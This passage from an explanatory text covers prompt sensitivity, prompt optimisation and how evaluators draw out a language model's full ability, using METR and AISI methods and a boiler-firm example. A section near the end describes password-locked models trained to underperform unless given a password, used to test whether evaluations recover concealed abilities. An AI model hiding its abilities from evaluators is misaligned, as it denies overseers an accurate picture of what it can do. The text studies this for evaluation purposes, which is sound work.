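Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that many of the answers marked wrong were correct but in an unexpected form. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o wrote the templates, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the request for an answer, but not the question. They used greedy decoding so that random sampling would not affect the comparison.

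The researchers then scored the models in two ways. The traditional method follows rigid rules. On multiple-choice tests, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and counts the most probable one as its choice, so the model never writes an answer. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the software counts the words that an answer shares with the expected one. In the other method, a second model read each written answer beside the correct one and judged whether they meant the same thing.

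On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the open model Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates, which is roughly the typical distance from the average, was 28 percentage points with rigid scoring and half a point with the model judge. Gemma-2 could answer most of the questions with any of the templates, but the probability of an option label depends heavily on the text before it. Liu and Chu similarly found that, inside small models, the template generally influenced the raw scores of tokens more than the question did.

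Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was always the same, and 0 means the orders were unrelated. Each row of the table uses the same models for both scoring methods. The last column comes from a separate check, in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each test.

| Test | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same verdict for all 12 templates |
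|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

Rules can work as well as a judge if they allow for different forms of the same answer. The scoring software for MATH, a set of competition problems, recognises equivalent expressions, and it ranked the models as consistently as the judge did.

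Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may come more from how answers are evaluated than from the models. Their evidence supports this well for average scores, but less well for single answers. Even with human graders, at least one template changed the verdict on 27% of all questions, and on 48% of the difficult ones in GPQA Diamond. Agreement among 12 templates is a strict standard, because if each template had an independent 2.6% chance of departing from the usual verdict, at least one would depart on 27% of questions. The changes also partly cancel in an average, as they did in Wharton's tests of politeness, but they don't cancel for someone who asks a single question.

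### Sensitivity that remains

In the thesis's own experiments, Sadrieh measured how much the best template depends on the example. Sadrieh trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in various ways and tested them on 11 unfamiliar datasets, with 5 to 15 templates each. Sadrieh then compared the gap between the best and worst templates over a whole dataset with the gap on individual examples. If one template were best for every example and another always worst, the two gaps would be equal. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between template and example, so a template that helped with one example often hurt on another, and choosing the best template overall can't remove that variability.

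This figure probably doesn't apply to large assistants, since it fell from 66% in the smaller Qwen model to 41% in the larger one. Sadrieh also scored answers by their overlap with the expected text, so some of the variability may again reflect the form of the answers rather than their content. And picking the best and worst of up to 15 templates for every example selects extreme cases by design.

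In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked at individual words. They took 12,000 instructions, had a model write ten variants of each, and collected one answer to every version. A model judge scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with high average scores had more consistent scores across their versions and more often contained technical terms and explicit directions. One of the paper's examples replaces "Check the inputs" with "Validate function parameters".

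That replacement adds information, since "check the inputs" could also mean checking whether the values are sensible. Many of the variants weren't paraphrases either, because they added irrelevant historical trivia, made the request vaguer or contained typing errors. Much of the link between high scores and consistency, which Xie and colleagues call a scaling law, could be arithmetic. If ten versions score 90 and one scores 10, the bad answer lowers the average to 83 and also creates almost all of the spread. With only one answer per version, the spread may also include variation between runs. The study therefore supports the advice to be specific, but it gives a poor estimate of how much synonyms matter.

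Small changes in the wording of a creative request still affect what current models produce. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (*AlienBench*, 2026) asked ten models to describe a creature from another planet, and model judges counted how many of ten features differed from those of animals on Earth. Across five rewordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average count ranged from 2.13 to 5.07. Each average covers only ten answers, but chance alone would typically produce a range of about 0.8 if those answers varied as much as the answers to the original prompt.

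The rewordings may not have meant the same thing. All ten models scored higher, by an average of 2.4 points, when the prompt asked for an "organism" instead of a "creature". An organism can be a fungus or a microbe, so a model could reasonably depart further from animals. GPT-6 Astra's highest average came from a prompt that asked for a being that had "evolved" on its planet, a word that may draw attention to biology.

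People react to wording too. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same variations of instructions for classifying text. Changing the set of labels affected both groups' answers, but typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than models. A changed answer therefore indicates a defect only if the change in wording should not have mattered to a careful reader.

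### When the judge's instructions matter

A model judge that replaces rigid rules needs its own prompt, and its verdicts may depend on how that prompt is worded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), using five models, 12 datasets and five versions of each judge's instructions. The judge was asked "Is the response understandable?" in one version and whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend" in another.

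The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all verdicts match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. When a judge ran five times with the same instructions at a temperature close to zero, kappa was 0.89. Across the five versions of the instructions, it averaged 0.40 in the detailed results, though the paper's text also gives 0.24. People who graded with the same variations reached 0.80, but the comparison is approximate because the researchers rescaled the human figures.

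Agreement depended on what the judge had to assess. Kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence, 0.47 for whether it was correct, and only 0.26 for the general quality of a dialogue. With identical instructions and a temperature of 0.7, kappa was 0.39, so a judge's verdicts at an ordinary temperature may differ about as often as they do when its instructions change.

These results weaken Hua and colleagues' case less than they might seem to. Their judge only had to decide whether a short answer matched the correct one. The judges of correctness in the later study gave marks from 1 to 5, and under kappa, a 4 and a 5 count as a disagreement. Hua and colleagues also repeated their ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got almost the same averages. But they didn't report rewording the judge's instructions, so that part of their method remains untested.

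A model judge is safest when it has a correct answer to compare against and a narrow decision to make. For questions of taste, Subasic and colleagues recommend combining verdicts from several versions of the judge's instructions. Using all five of their versions every time makes grading five times as expensive, but a selective method kept 86% of the improvement in consistency at about twice the cost of a single verdict.

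### Comparing two prompts

The boiler firm can avoid most of these problems because its question has a definite answer. An engineer can label each of the 200 reports "tonight" or "can wait" before the manager tries either prompt. The scoring rule should accept any reply with clear advice, however it is worded. The manager should count unclear replies separately, since they point to a problem with format. If people or a model must grade the replies, the manager should not show them which prompt produced each one.

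*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure of sensitivity for classification tasks that doesn't require an answer key. It counts how often the model's answer changes when the prompt changes. If the model puts the same report into different categories under two versions of a prompt, at least one of the answers must be wrong. Agreement is less informative, because both answers could be wrong in the same way.

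Both prompts should face the same 200 reports, so that neither gets an easier set. Suppose the results are:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| A wrong | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Only the 30 reports on which the prompts disagree affect the comparison. B wins 20 of them and A wins 10, which gives B its lead of 5 points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the variance of such a lead as *v*/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions and

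v = q − Δ²

Here *q* is the share of questions on which the prompts disagree, and Δ is the difference in their accuracy. With *q* = 0.15 and Δ = 0.05, the variance of the per-question difference is *v* = *q* − Δ² = 0.1475. For 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.1475/200), or 2.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval for Δ runs from about −0.3 to 10.3 points.

The interval just includes zero, so the prompts could be equally good, although the test doesn't show that they are. If B costs no more to run, the manager can reasonably use it, but shouldn't claim that it is 5 points better. If each prompt had been tested on a separate set of 200 reports and the scores had been the same, the interval would have been much wider, from −3.7 to 13.7. If B really is 5 points better and the prompts' results keep differing at this rate, the manager would need about 460 reports for an 80% chance of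 detecting the difference. Detecting a true difference of 2 points would take about 2,900.

Some of the 30 disagreements may come from run-to-run variation. The manager can check by running prompt A on the same reports again. Suppose the two runs of A reach different verdicts on 20 of the 200 reports, and B is equally variable. Chance differences between runs then account for about 0.10 of the 0.1475 in the formula. Running each prompt five times and averaging would cut that part to 0.02 and *v* to 0.0675. If B still led by 5 points, the interval would be 1.4 to 8.6, which excludes zero.

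More runs narrow the interval, but even unlimited runs would leave it extending 3 points either side of the estimate, because there are only 200 reports. Extra runs can't make up for too few questions, as the ARENA project's seven original prompts showed. A model can also give steady results on repeated runs and still be sensitive to wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick the 20 most important genes from a list. Some made almost the same selection each time they received the same prompt, but a very different one when the prompt changed slightly.

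The manager should also read the 30 reports on which the two prompts gave different results, because A may be the better prompt despite its lower score if it catches gas leaks that B misses.

An individual can do a smaller version of this with old requests. Someone who writes the same kind of summary every week could run two prompts on ten past documents, hide which prompt produced which summary, and pick the better one each time. Ten documents can reveal only a large difference. Even if one prompt won every comparison that wasn't a tie, it would need at least six wins for the result to meet the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance.

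### Why the best of many prompts disappoints

People usually test more than two prompts. Suppose the manager writes 20, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on a separate set of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 79%. On new questions, the prompt with that score will score about 70%.

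Using the same 100 questions for all the prompts reduces this error, because an easy set then raises every score alike. But if each pair of prompts disagrees on 15% of the questions, luck alone will still put the top-scoring prompt about 5 points above the average.

Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead may be genuine. Hu and Tang adapt a formula that animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will appear in its offspring. If *s* is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and *e* is the standard error of their measured scores, the genuine share of the lead is

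s²/(s² + e²)

Suppose the 20 prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each prompt is again tested on its own set of 100 questions. The top-scoring prompt would be about 9.3 points above the average, but on new questions its lead would be only 1.5 points, or 16% of the original lead.

Hu and Tang measured this error in a system that improves its own prompt. A small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions in each round, tried them on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for choosing. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on the other 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

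The first revision of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current one, depending on the model and task. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a prompt that was already competent and chose between versions by their results on 16 questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on unseen questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

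The stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried for accepting new prompts did not lead to better final prompts. On one task, requiring a statistically significant win lost much of the real gain, because the system rejected good revisions along with bad ones. It therefore makes sense to choose the top-scoring prompt without trusting its score. In their experiments, testing the original and final prompts on 64 fresh questions reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Anyone who reports such a gain should also say how many prompts they tried.

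### Automatic prompt search

Software can write and test prompts far faster than a person, but its scores show only how often a prompt fails, not why. An early method, APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), had a language model propose instructions from sample inputs and outputs, then kept those that scored best. OPRO (Optimization by Prompting) also showed the model its earlier prompts with their scores so it could try to improve on them.

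Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), a method that also learns from a written record of what went wrong. The user supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of example tasks and a way to score the results. The search then works as follows.

1. The software divides the examples into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a validation set, which it uses to choose between prompts. It scores the starting prompt on the whole validation set.
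2. It picks a prompt to improve. A prompt qualifies if it has the best score on at least one validation example and no other prompt beats it overall, and one that leads on more examples has a higher chance of selection. This keeps a prompt that handles a few unusual cases well, even if its average is mediocre.
3. It runs that prompt on a few feedback examples and records the model's working, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as an error message.
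4. A language model reads the prompt and this record, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
5. The software runs the revision on the same few examples. If the score hasn't improved, it discards the revision. Otherwise it scores the revision on the whole validation set and adds it to the collection.
6. It returns to the second step until it has used up its budget, then delivers the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

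The model that writes the revisions never sees the validation examples, as *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) explains. It therefore can't copy their answers into the prompt, but the software still uses scores on those examples to choose between revisions.

An example from Agrawal and colleagues shows what such a search changes. The task was to write a second search query for a question that needs information from several documents. The starting prompt only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first document. GEPA's version fills most of a page. It explains that the query should find what the first search missed, warns against paraphrasing the original question, and suggests looking for a larger entity that the summary mentions. For instance, if the summary gives the population of one parish and the question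 asks about the whole region, the query should name the region. GEPA added task details that the original prompt lacked, rather than just replacing words with synonyms.

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat MIPROv2, an earlier method that searches among a fixed set of proposed instructions, by more than 10%. It also beat GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's parameters, by an average of 6% over six tasks and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 runs, and GEPA used up to 35 times fewer. The tests used Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, so the gains may be smaller for current models that need less explanation.

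The search can still take thousands of runs. In the experiments reported in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), GEPA ran through the full validation set 30 times. With 200 validation examples, that would mean 6,000 runs before counting the feedback examples. The paper's proposed variants needed 20 passes and did best on seven of ten combinations of model and test. The search may be worthwhile for a company that runs one prompt thousands of times a day, but it isn't for someone who needs a single good answer.

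### Gains that disappear on new questions

GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation score, so that score has the same selection error as the score of the best of 20 handwritten prompts. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with only 16 validation questions and tested its prompts on 600 others. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

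| Task | Gain on the 16 validation questions | Gain on 600 unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

The gain on TREC was real but half as large as it looked. On GSM8K the model already got 95% right, so it had almost no room to improve. When GEPA started from the best prompt it had already found, it reported further gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points respectively. These figures don't cast doubt on the results Agrawal and colleagues published, because those results came from separate test questions.

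With 256 validation questions and the same number of runs, the reported and true gains differed by at most 3 points, but the prompts were no better. Checking each prompt on 256 questions used so many runs that GEPA had found only three candidates. Even when Hu and Tang more than doubled the number of runs, the true gain on TREC was about the same with 16 validation questions (18.5 points) as with 256 (19.0). So for GEPA, a small validation set mainly made the reported gain less accurate. MIPROv2 did find better prompts with the larger set, gaining 11.4 points on TREC instead of 5.8.

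The final test questions must also be different enough from the earlier ones. If an earlier question and a test question come from the same article, a prompt that contains facts about that article will seem more generally effective than it is. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) avoids this by grouping tasks by source article before dividing them. GEPA used 24 tasks to improve the prompt and another 24 to choose between versions, and the final test had 500 tasks on 254 topics that appeared in neither set.

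The boiler firm could do the same with its 200 reports. It might let GEPA learn from 30 reports and use another 70 to choose the best prompt, then compare that prompt with the original on the remaining 100. The firm should put all the reports from one customer in the same group, since they may describe the same boiler. If the two prompts produce different results on 15% of the final 100 reports, the 95% interval will extend about 7.6 points either side of the measured gain. A test of that size could confirm a large improvement, but the firm would need more reports to confirm one of 5 points.

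## Finding the limit of a model's ability in an evaluation

One prompt can beat another in a careful comparison even though both fall far short of what the model could do. *Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's ability, by prompting or other means. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between how a model performs in a given test and how it could perform with better elicitation. Evaluators can't measure the gap exactly because nobody knows the best possible set-up, so they try to narrow it and then estimate what remains.

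A success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. If the boiler firm's chatbot recognises a dangerous fault, the model has that ability, but if it misses the fault, the model may lack the ability or the prompt may have been poor. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2020, in a discussion of GPT-3, that samples of a model's output can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Branwen had often seen people report failures that a better prompt fixed. *GPT-3*, a post about writing fiction with the model, makes the same argument and illustrates it with story openings from four slightly different prompts.

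A success can also mislead, because the model may have memorised the answer, guessed it or benefited from a fault in the scoring, or the prompt may have given the solution away. Taken too far, the argument that a better prompt might have worked would also excuse every failure, since there is always another prompt to try. A failure is good evidence of a model's limit only when the evaluators have tried hard to prevent it and have explained what they did.

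### What repeated attempts can show

If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, a single attempt fails 95% of the time, but 20 independent attempts produce at least one success about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). An evaluator who tries once will usually conclude that the model can't do something it can do.

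A model that fails a task 20 times in a row may still have a success rate above zero. With a success rate of about 14%, it would fail all 20 attempts 5% of the time, so 14% is the upper limit at 95% confidence, found by solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 straight failures.

The limit applies only to the prompt, tools and settings used in those attempts. If the software cuts off the last line of the task, 300 attempts will fail for the same reason as the first 20.

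An average over many tasks can also hide what repetition would reveal. Suppose two models each score 5% on a set of 100 tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 5% on every task | 100% on five tasks, 0% on the rest |
| Average score with one attempt | 5% | 5% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts, on average | 64 | 5 |

Model A can do most of the tasks some of the time, while Model B can do a few of them every time. The evaluator has to run each task several times to tell them apart.

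Whether 64 tasks is a fair measure of Model A depends on whether the user can tell which attempts succeeded. A programmer can run 20 versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a customer with 20 conflicting pieces of advice about a boiler can't test them that way. The 5% is therefore closer to what the customer would get.

### Reading the failures

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published guidelines for measuring what a model could do with moderate further effort. The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set, for improving the set-up, and a test set, for the final score. The model first gets basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best available *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The evaluator then reads the transcripts of failed runs and sorts the failures into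 three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off part of the instructions, or the model declines to answer | Fix it and run the task again, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or leave it as a failure after a reasonable attempt to fix it on the development set |

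A failure is spurious if it has little to do with the model's ability. According to METR, an attentive person without special knowledge of the subject should be able to notice and correct such a failure, and the same mistake should recur in the same direction. If the boiler chatbot always replies as if an engineer has already visited, one sentence in the prompt may fix this. If it confuses two pressure faults, sometimes one way and sometimes the other, it may lack the knowledge to tell them apart.

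Counting a spurious failure as a success saves time, but it can inflate the score, because the model might have failed later for a real reason. METR accepts this risk because it aims to avoid underestimating dangerous abilities. Someone choosing a model for ordinary work should fix the cause of the spurious failure and rerun the task.

The pattern of scores can also reveal problems. Success should become rarer as tasks get harder, so a low score on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated attempts at a ten-point task suggest that the instructions are ambiguous, the software sometimes crashes, or a lucky guess earns a high score.

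Reading every transcript takes a lot of work. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) generates thousands of them. METR expected that developers could train GPT-4 to identify spurious failures accurately, and the job should be easier for today's models. METR called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expected.

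### Gains from training, tools and scaffolds

In a companion report, METR (2024) measured how much several of these steps help on 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server, fixing a faulty computer and estimating unknown quantities. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before post-training and 30% in its June 2023 version. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate setup, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. The success rate rose to 38%, but each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the rise from 30% to 38% may be due to chance.

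METR may have somewhat overestimated the gain from post-training, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It may have underestimated the gain from scaffolding, because it tried a limited set of techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service. METR tentatively concluded that an agent is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it well for such work.

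A more elaborate scaffold can also make a model perform worse. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and an agent built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. An evaluator should therefore compare several scaffolds on the development set and use the best one for the final test. Searching for a better prompt in the same way can also help, if the final test uses new tasks.

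AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Under the protocol, researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot and try all the promising prompting techniques. They report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, which saves colleagues from repeating the failures and makes it easier to check a claim that elicitation was thorough.

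### More computation

A model working as an agent can spend tokens on planning, trying an approach, checking the result and starting again, but an evaluation usually stops it at a fixed token budget. In 2024, METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. More recent models can use far more, and AISI and the security company Irregular argued in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large budgets to see what these models can do.

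AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its set of narrow cybersecurity problems were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. It also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%.

AISI also estimated how long a cybersecurity task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, for a model to still succeed 80% of the time. For the leading models, this length rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens needed grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. It can therefore also make progress look slower. Across the past year's models, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

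One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even with a sufficient budget, a few attempts can miss what a model is able to do. The Decoder reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an evaluator who tried three times would see only failures about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

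More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running a program. This fits the earlier evidence that models correct themselves best on tasks with clear rules.

To find the limit of a model's ability, evaluators may allow it a very large number of tokens and attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), each run gets 5 to 30 million tokens. When the record of the run becomes too long, the model replaces earlier parts with a summary. It can submit up to 999 answers, but the run ends early if a model judge finds at least three consecutive submissions equivalent.

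Allowing many submissions suits a task such as breaking into a computer, where the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked, but it would reward guessing on a multiple-choice test. An evaluator should therefore report the number of submissions along with the token budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

### Fine-tuning as a check

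A model's habits can sometimes make every prompt fail. For example, the model may decline a question, or describe how to do a task instead of doing it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, can change such habits.

If training on a few dozen examples raises the score sharply, the model probably had the ability already, because so few examples could hardly teach a difficult skill. Tens of thousands of examples might teach it, so a higher score after that much training doesn't show that the model already had the ability. The examples must also exclude solutions to the test tasks, or the model may memorise them.

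Whether the fine-tuned score matters depends on who could fine-tune the model. Anyone can do so if the weights are public, and a thief could do so with stolen weights. The boiler firm's customers can't fine-tune its chatbot, so the score is of little use in predicting the answers they will get. The firm might still use it to decide whether fine-tuning would be worth the cost.

Finding the limit is harder when a model conceals an ability. Evaluators can test their methods on a *password-locked* model, trained to perform worse unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluation gives the same score with and without the lock, it has recovered the hidden ability. METR suggests this as an extra check but doesn't require it. *The Elicitation Game* compares elicitation techniques on models of this kind, including a new type trained by a different method. Such tests are valuable because researchers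 know the model's true ability in advance, which they never do with an ordinary model. But a technique that defeats an artificial lock may still miss an ability that a model conceals in some other way.

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that developers should include versions fine-tuned for particular tasks in their safety tests. A commenter objects that the most capable version usually doesn't exist at release, because outsiders later build better scaffolds. The reply is that companies sometimes have specialised versions of their own and don't appear to test even those. Both points can be right, since testing the strongest existing version would reduce how much the tests underestimate the model's ability, but developers would still need to leave a margin for later improvements.

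### Leaving a margin

At the end of METR's procedure, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover what better elicitation might add. Ideally, another team then tests the first claim by trying to beat the score.

The size of the margin can decide the outcome. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 30%. Adding the 8 points that METR gained from better scaffolding gives 38%, which is still below the threshold, but adding the 25 points that GPT-4 gained from post-training gives 55%. The smaller margin might suit a model that is already well trained for such tasks, and the larger one a model that has had little training. But both figures come from 2023 models and a mixed set of tasks, so neither is a safe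 default. AISI's results suggest that a margin for today's agents should also allow for larger token budgets.

Leading AI companies set out rules of this kind in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for identifying and managing severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries like aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. A framework combining the companies' best commitments would have scored 39% in that category.

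The scores cover much more than elicitation. They are also based on written commitments, so a company may test its models more thoroughly than its framework requires. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe". Without a measurable threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a margin is large enough. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

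### What published results leave out

Academic papers on what AI can do in medicine, law or education often test models that are already out of date. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records published from 2022 to early 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Where they could, they compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are only about three quarters as far apart on the index.

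That figure depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Few papers gave the date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that it was 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay would raise the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay would lower it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52 points. The evidence that most papers lag behind is therefore strong, but the size of the lag is uncertain.

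The papers also omitted much of what a reader needs to judge how well the model's ability was elicited. Only 21.2% of the full texts on models that can reason (111 of 524) reported whether reasoning was on, and only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at a diagnosis may be reading about a small model with no tools and its reasoning turned off.

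Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It asks for details such as the test date, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, prompting strategy and number of runs. They treat three items as essential:

- the exact version of the model
- whether the paper's claim concerns the best available models, models in common use or one particular class of model
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option

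These would take about two sentences. A separate specification for the same checklist instead lists the version and test date as essential, and no one has yet reconciled the two documents. Authors could easily report all four items.

Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a test of an outdated model may still have reached the right conclusion. They did not rerun any of the studies on newer models. If old models were the main reason for reports of failure, one might expect papers with negative conclusions to lag further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but they found no reliable sign of this.

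They overstate the importance of elicitation when they cite METR as showing that it matters much more than the version of the model. In METR's experiment, OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and METR's own improvements made much less difference.

Developers publish system cards, or model cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model and tend to give the set-up for a headline score. For example, Anthropic's 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a programming benchmark was an average over 25 trials at the highest thinking setting. These details show that the score reflects strong elicitation, and that a user with a lower setting may do worse. But disclosure in general seems to be declining. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 between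 its last two releases.

### When the test format changes the score

The cards usually report safety results for direct prompts, although many products put the model inside a scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models with direct prompts and with three scaffolds. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, and produced 60,112 scored answers.

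A smaller experiment with five models compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. It included two sets of questions that don't measure safety.

| Test | Change in score when the question became open-ended |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.6 points |
| Social bias | +4.8 points |
| Factual recall | −1.0 points (may be chance) |
| General knowledge | −9.2 points |

Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a model judge graded the open-ended ones. The differences may therefore come partly from the grading, as in Hua and colleagues' work on templates, and they don't show that removing the options makes a model safer.

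Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, which divides a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Dividing the task often removed the answer options, so the copies answered an open-ended question and a final step turned their replies into a choice. An evaluator who looked only at the final answers might have blamed the model for a fault in the scaffold.

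The average also hid opposite effects. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration separately. Opus 4.6 was the main model used to build the testing software, so the software could have favoured it in subtle ways. The main result for map-reduce held without Opus, but an independent team should repeat the study with different software.

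### Matching the effort to the question

Strong elicitation can overstate what ordinary users will get, since few write a scaffold or pay for 50 million tokens. AISI therefore relates its elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing power of the people whose misuse it wants to assess, an approach that also works for harmless tasks.

| Question | Suitable test | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
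| Do customers make better decisions with the chatbot? | The finished product, with real customers | Share of customers who choose correctly, compared with a control group |
| Can an employee rely on the model for a weekly task? | The employee's usual prompt and settings | Average success on a single attempt |
| Could a developer build a product for this task? | Several prompts, tools and a good scaffold | Success within an affordable budget |
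| Could a skilled attacker use the model to cause serious harm? | Fine-tuning, large budgets and many attempts | Highest success found, plus a margin |

The answers can change even if the model doesn't. As tokens get cheaper, a small company may be able to afford a budget that only a government institute can afford today. An evaluation of serious risks should allow for that, while a firm choosing a chatbot for this winter can use current prices.

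Two of these tests would help the boiler firm. If the model identifies urgent faults with a good scaffold but the finished chatbot often misses them, the firm should work on the prompt, the tools or the questions the chatbot asks. If the model still misses them after the firm has removed the spurious failures and tried better prompts and tools, a stronger model is more likely to help. Until a model passes, the firm should send those calls to an engineer.
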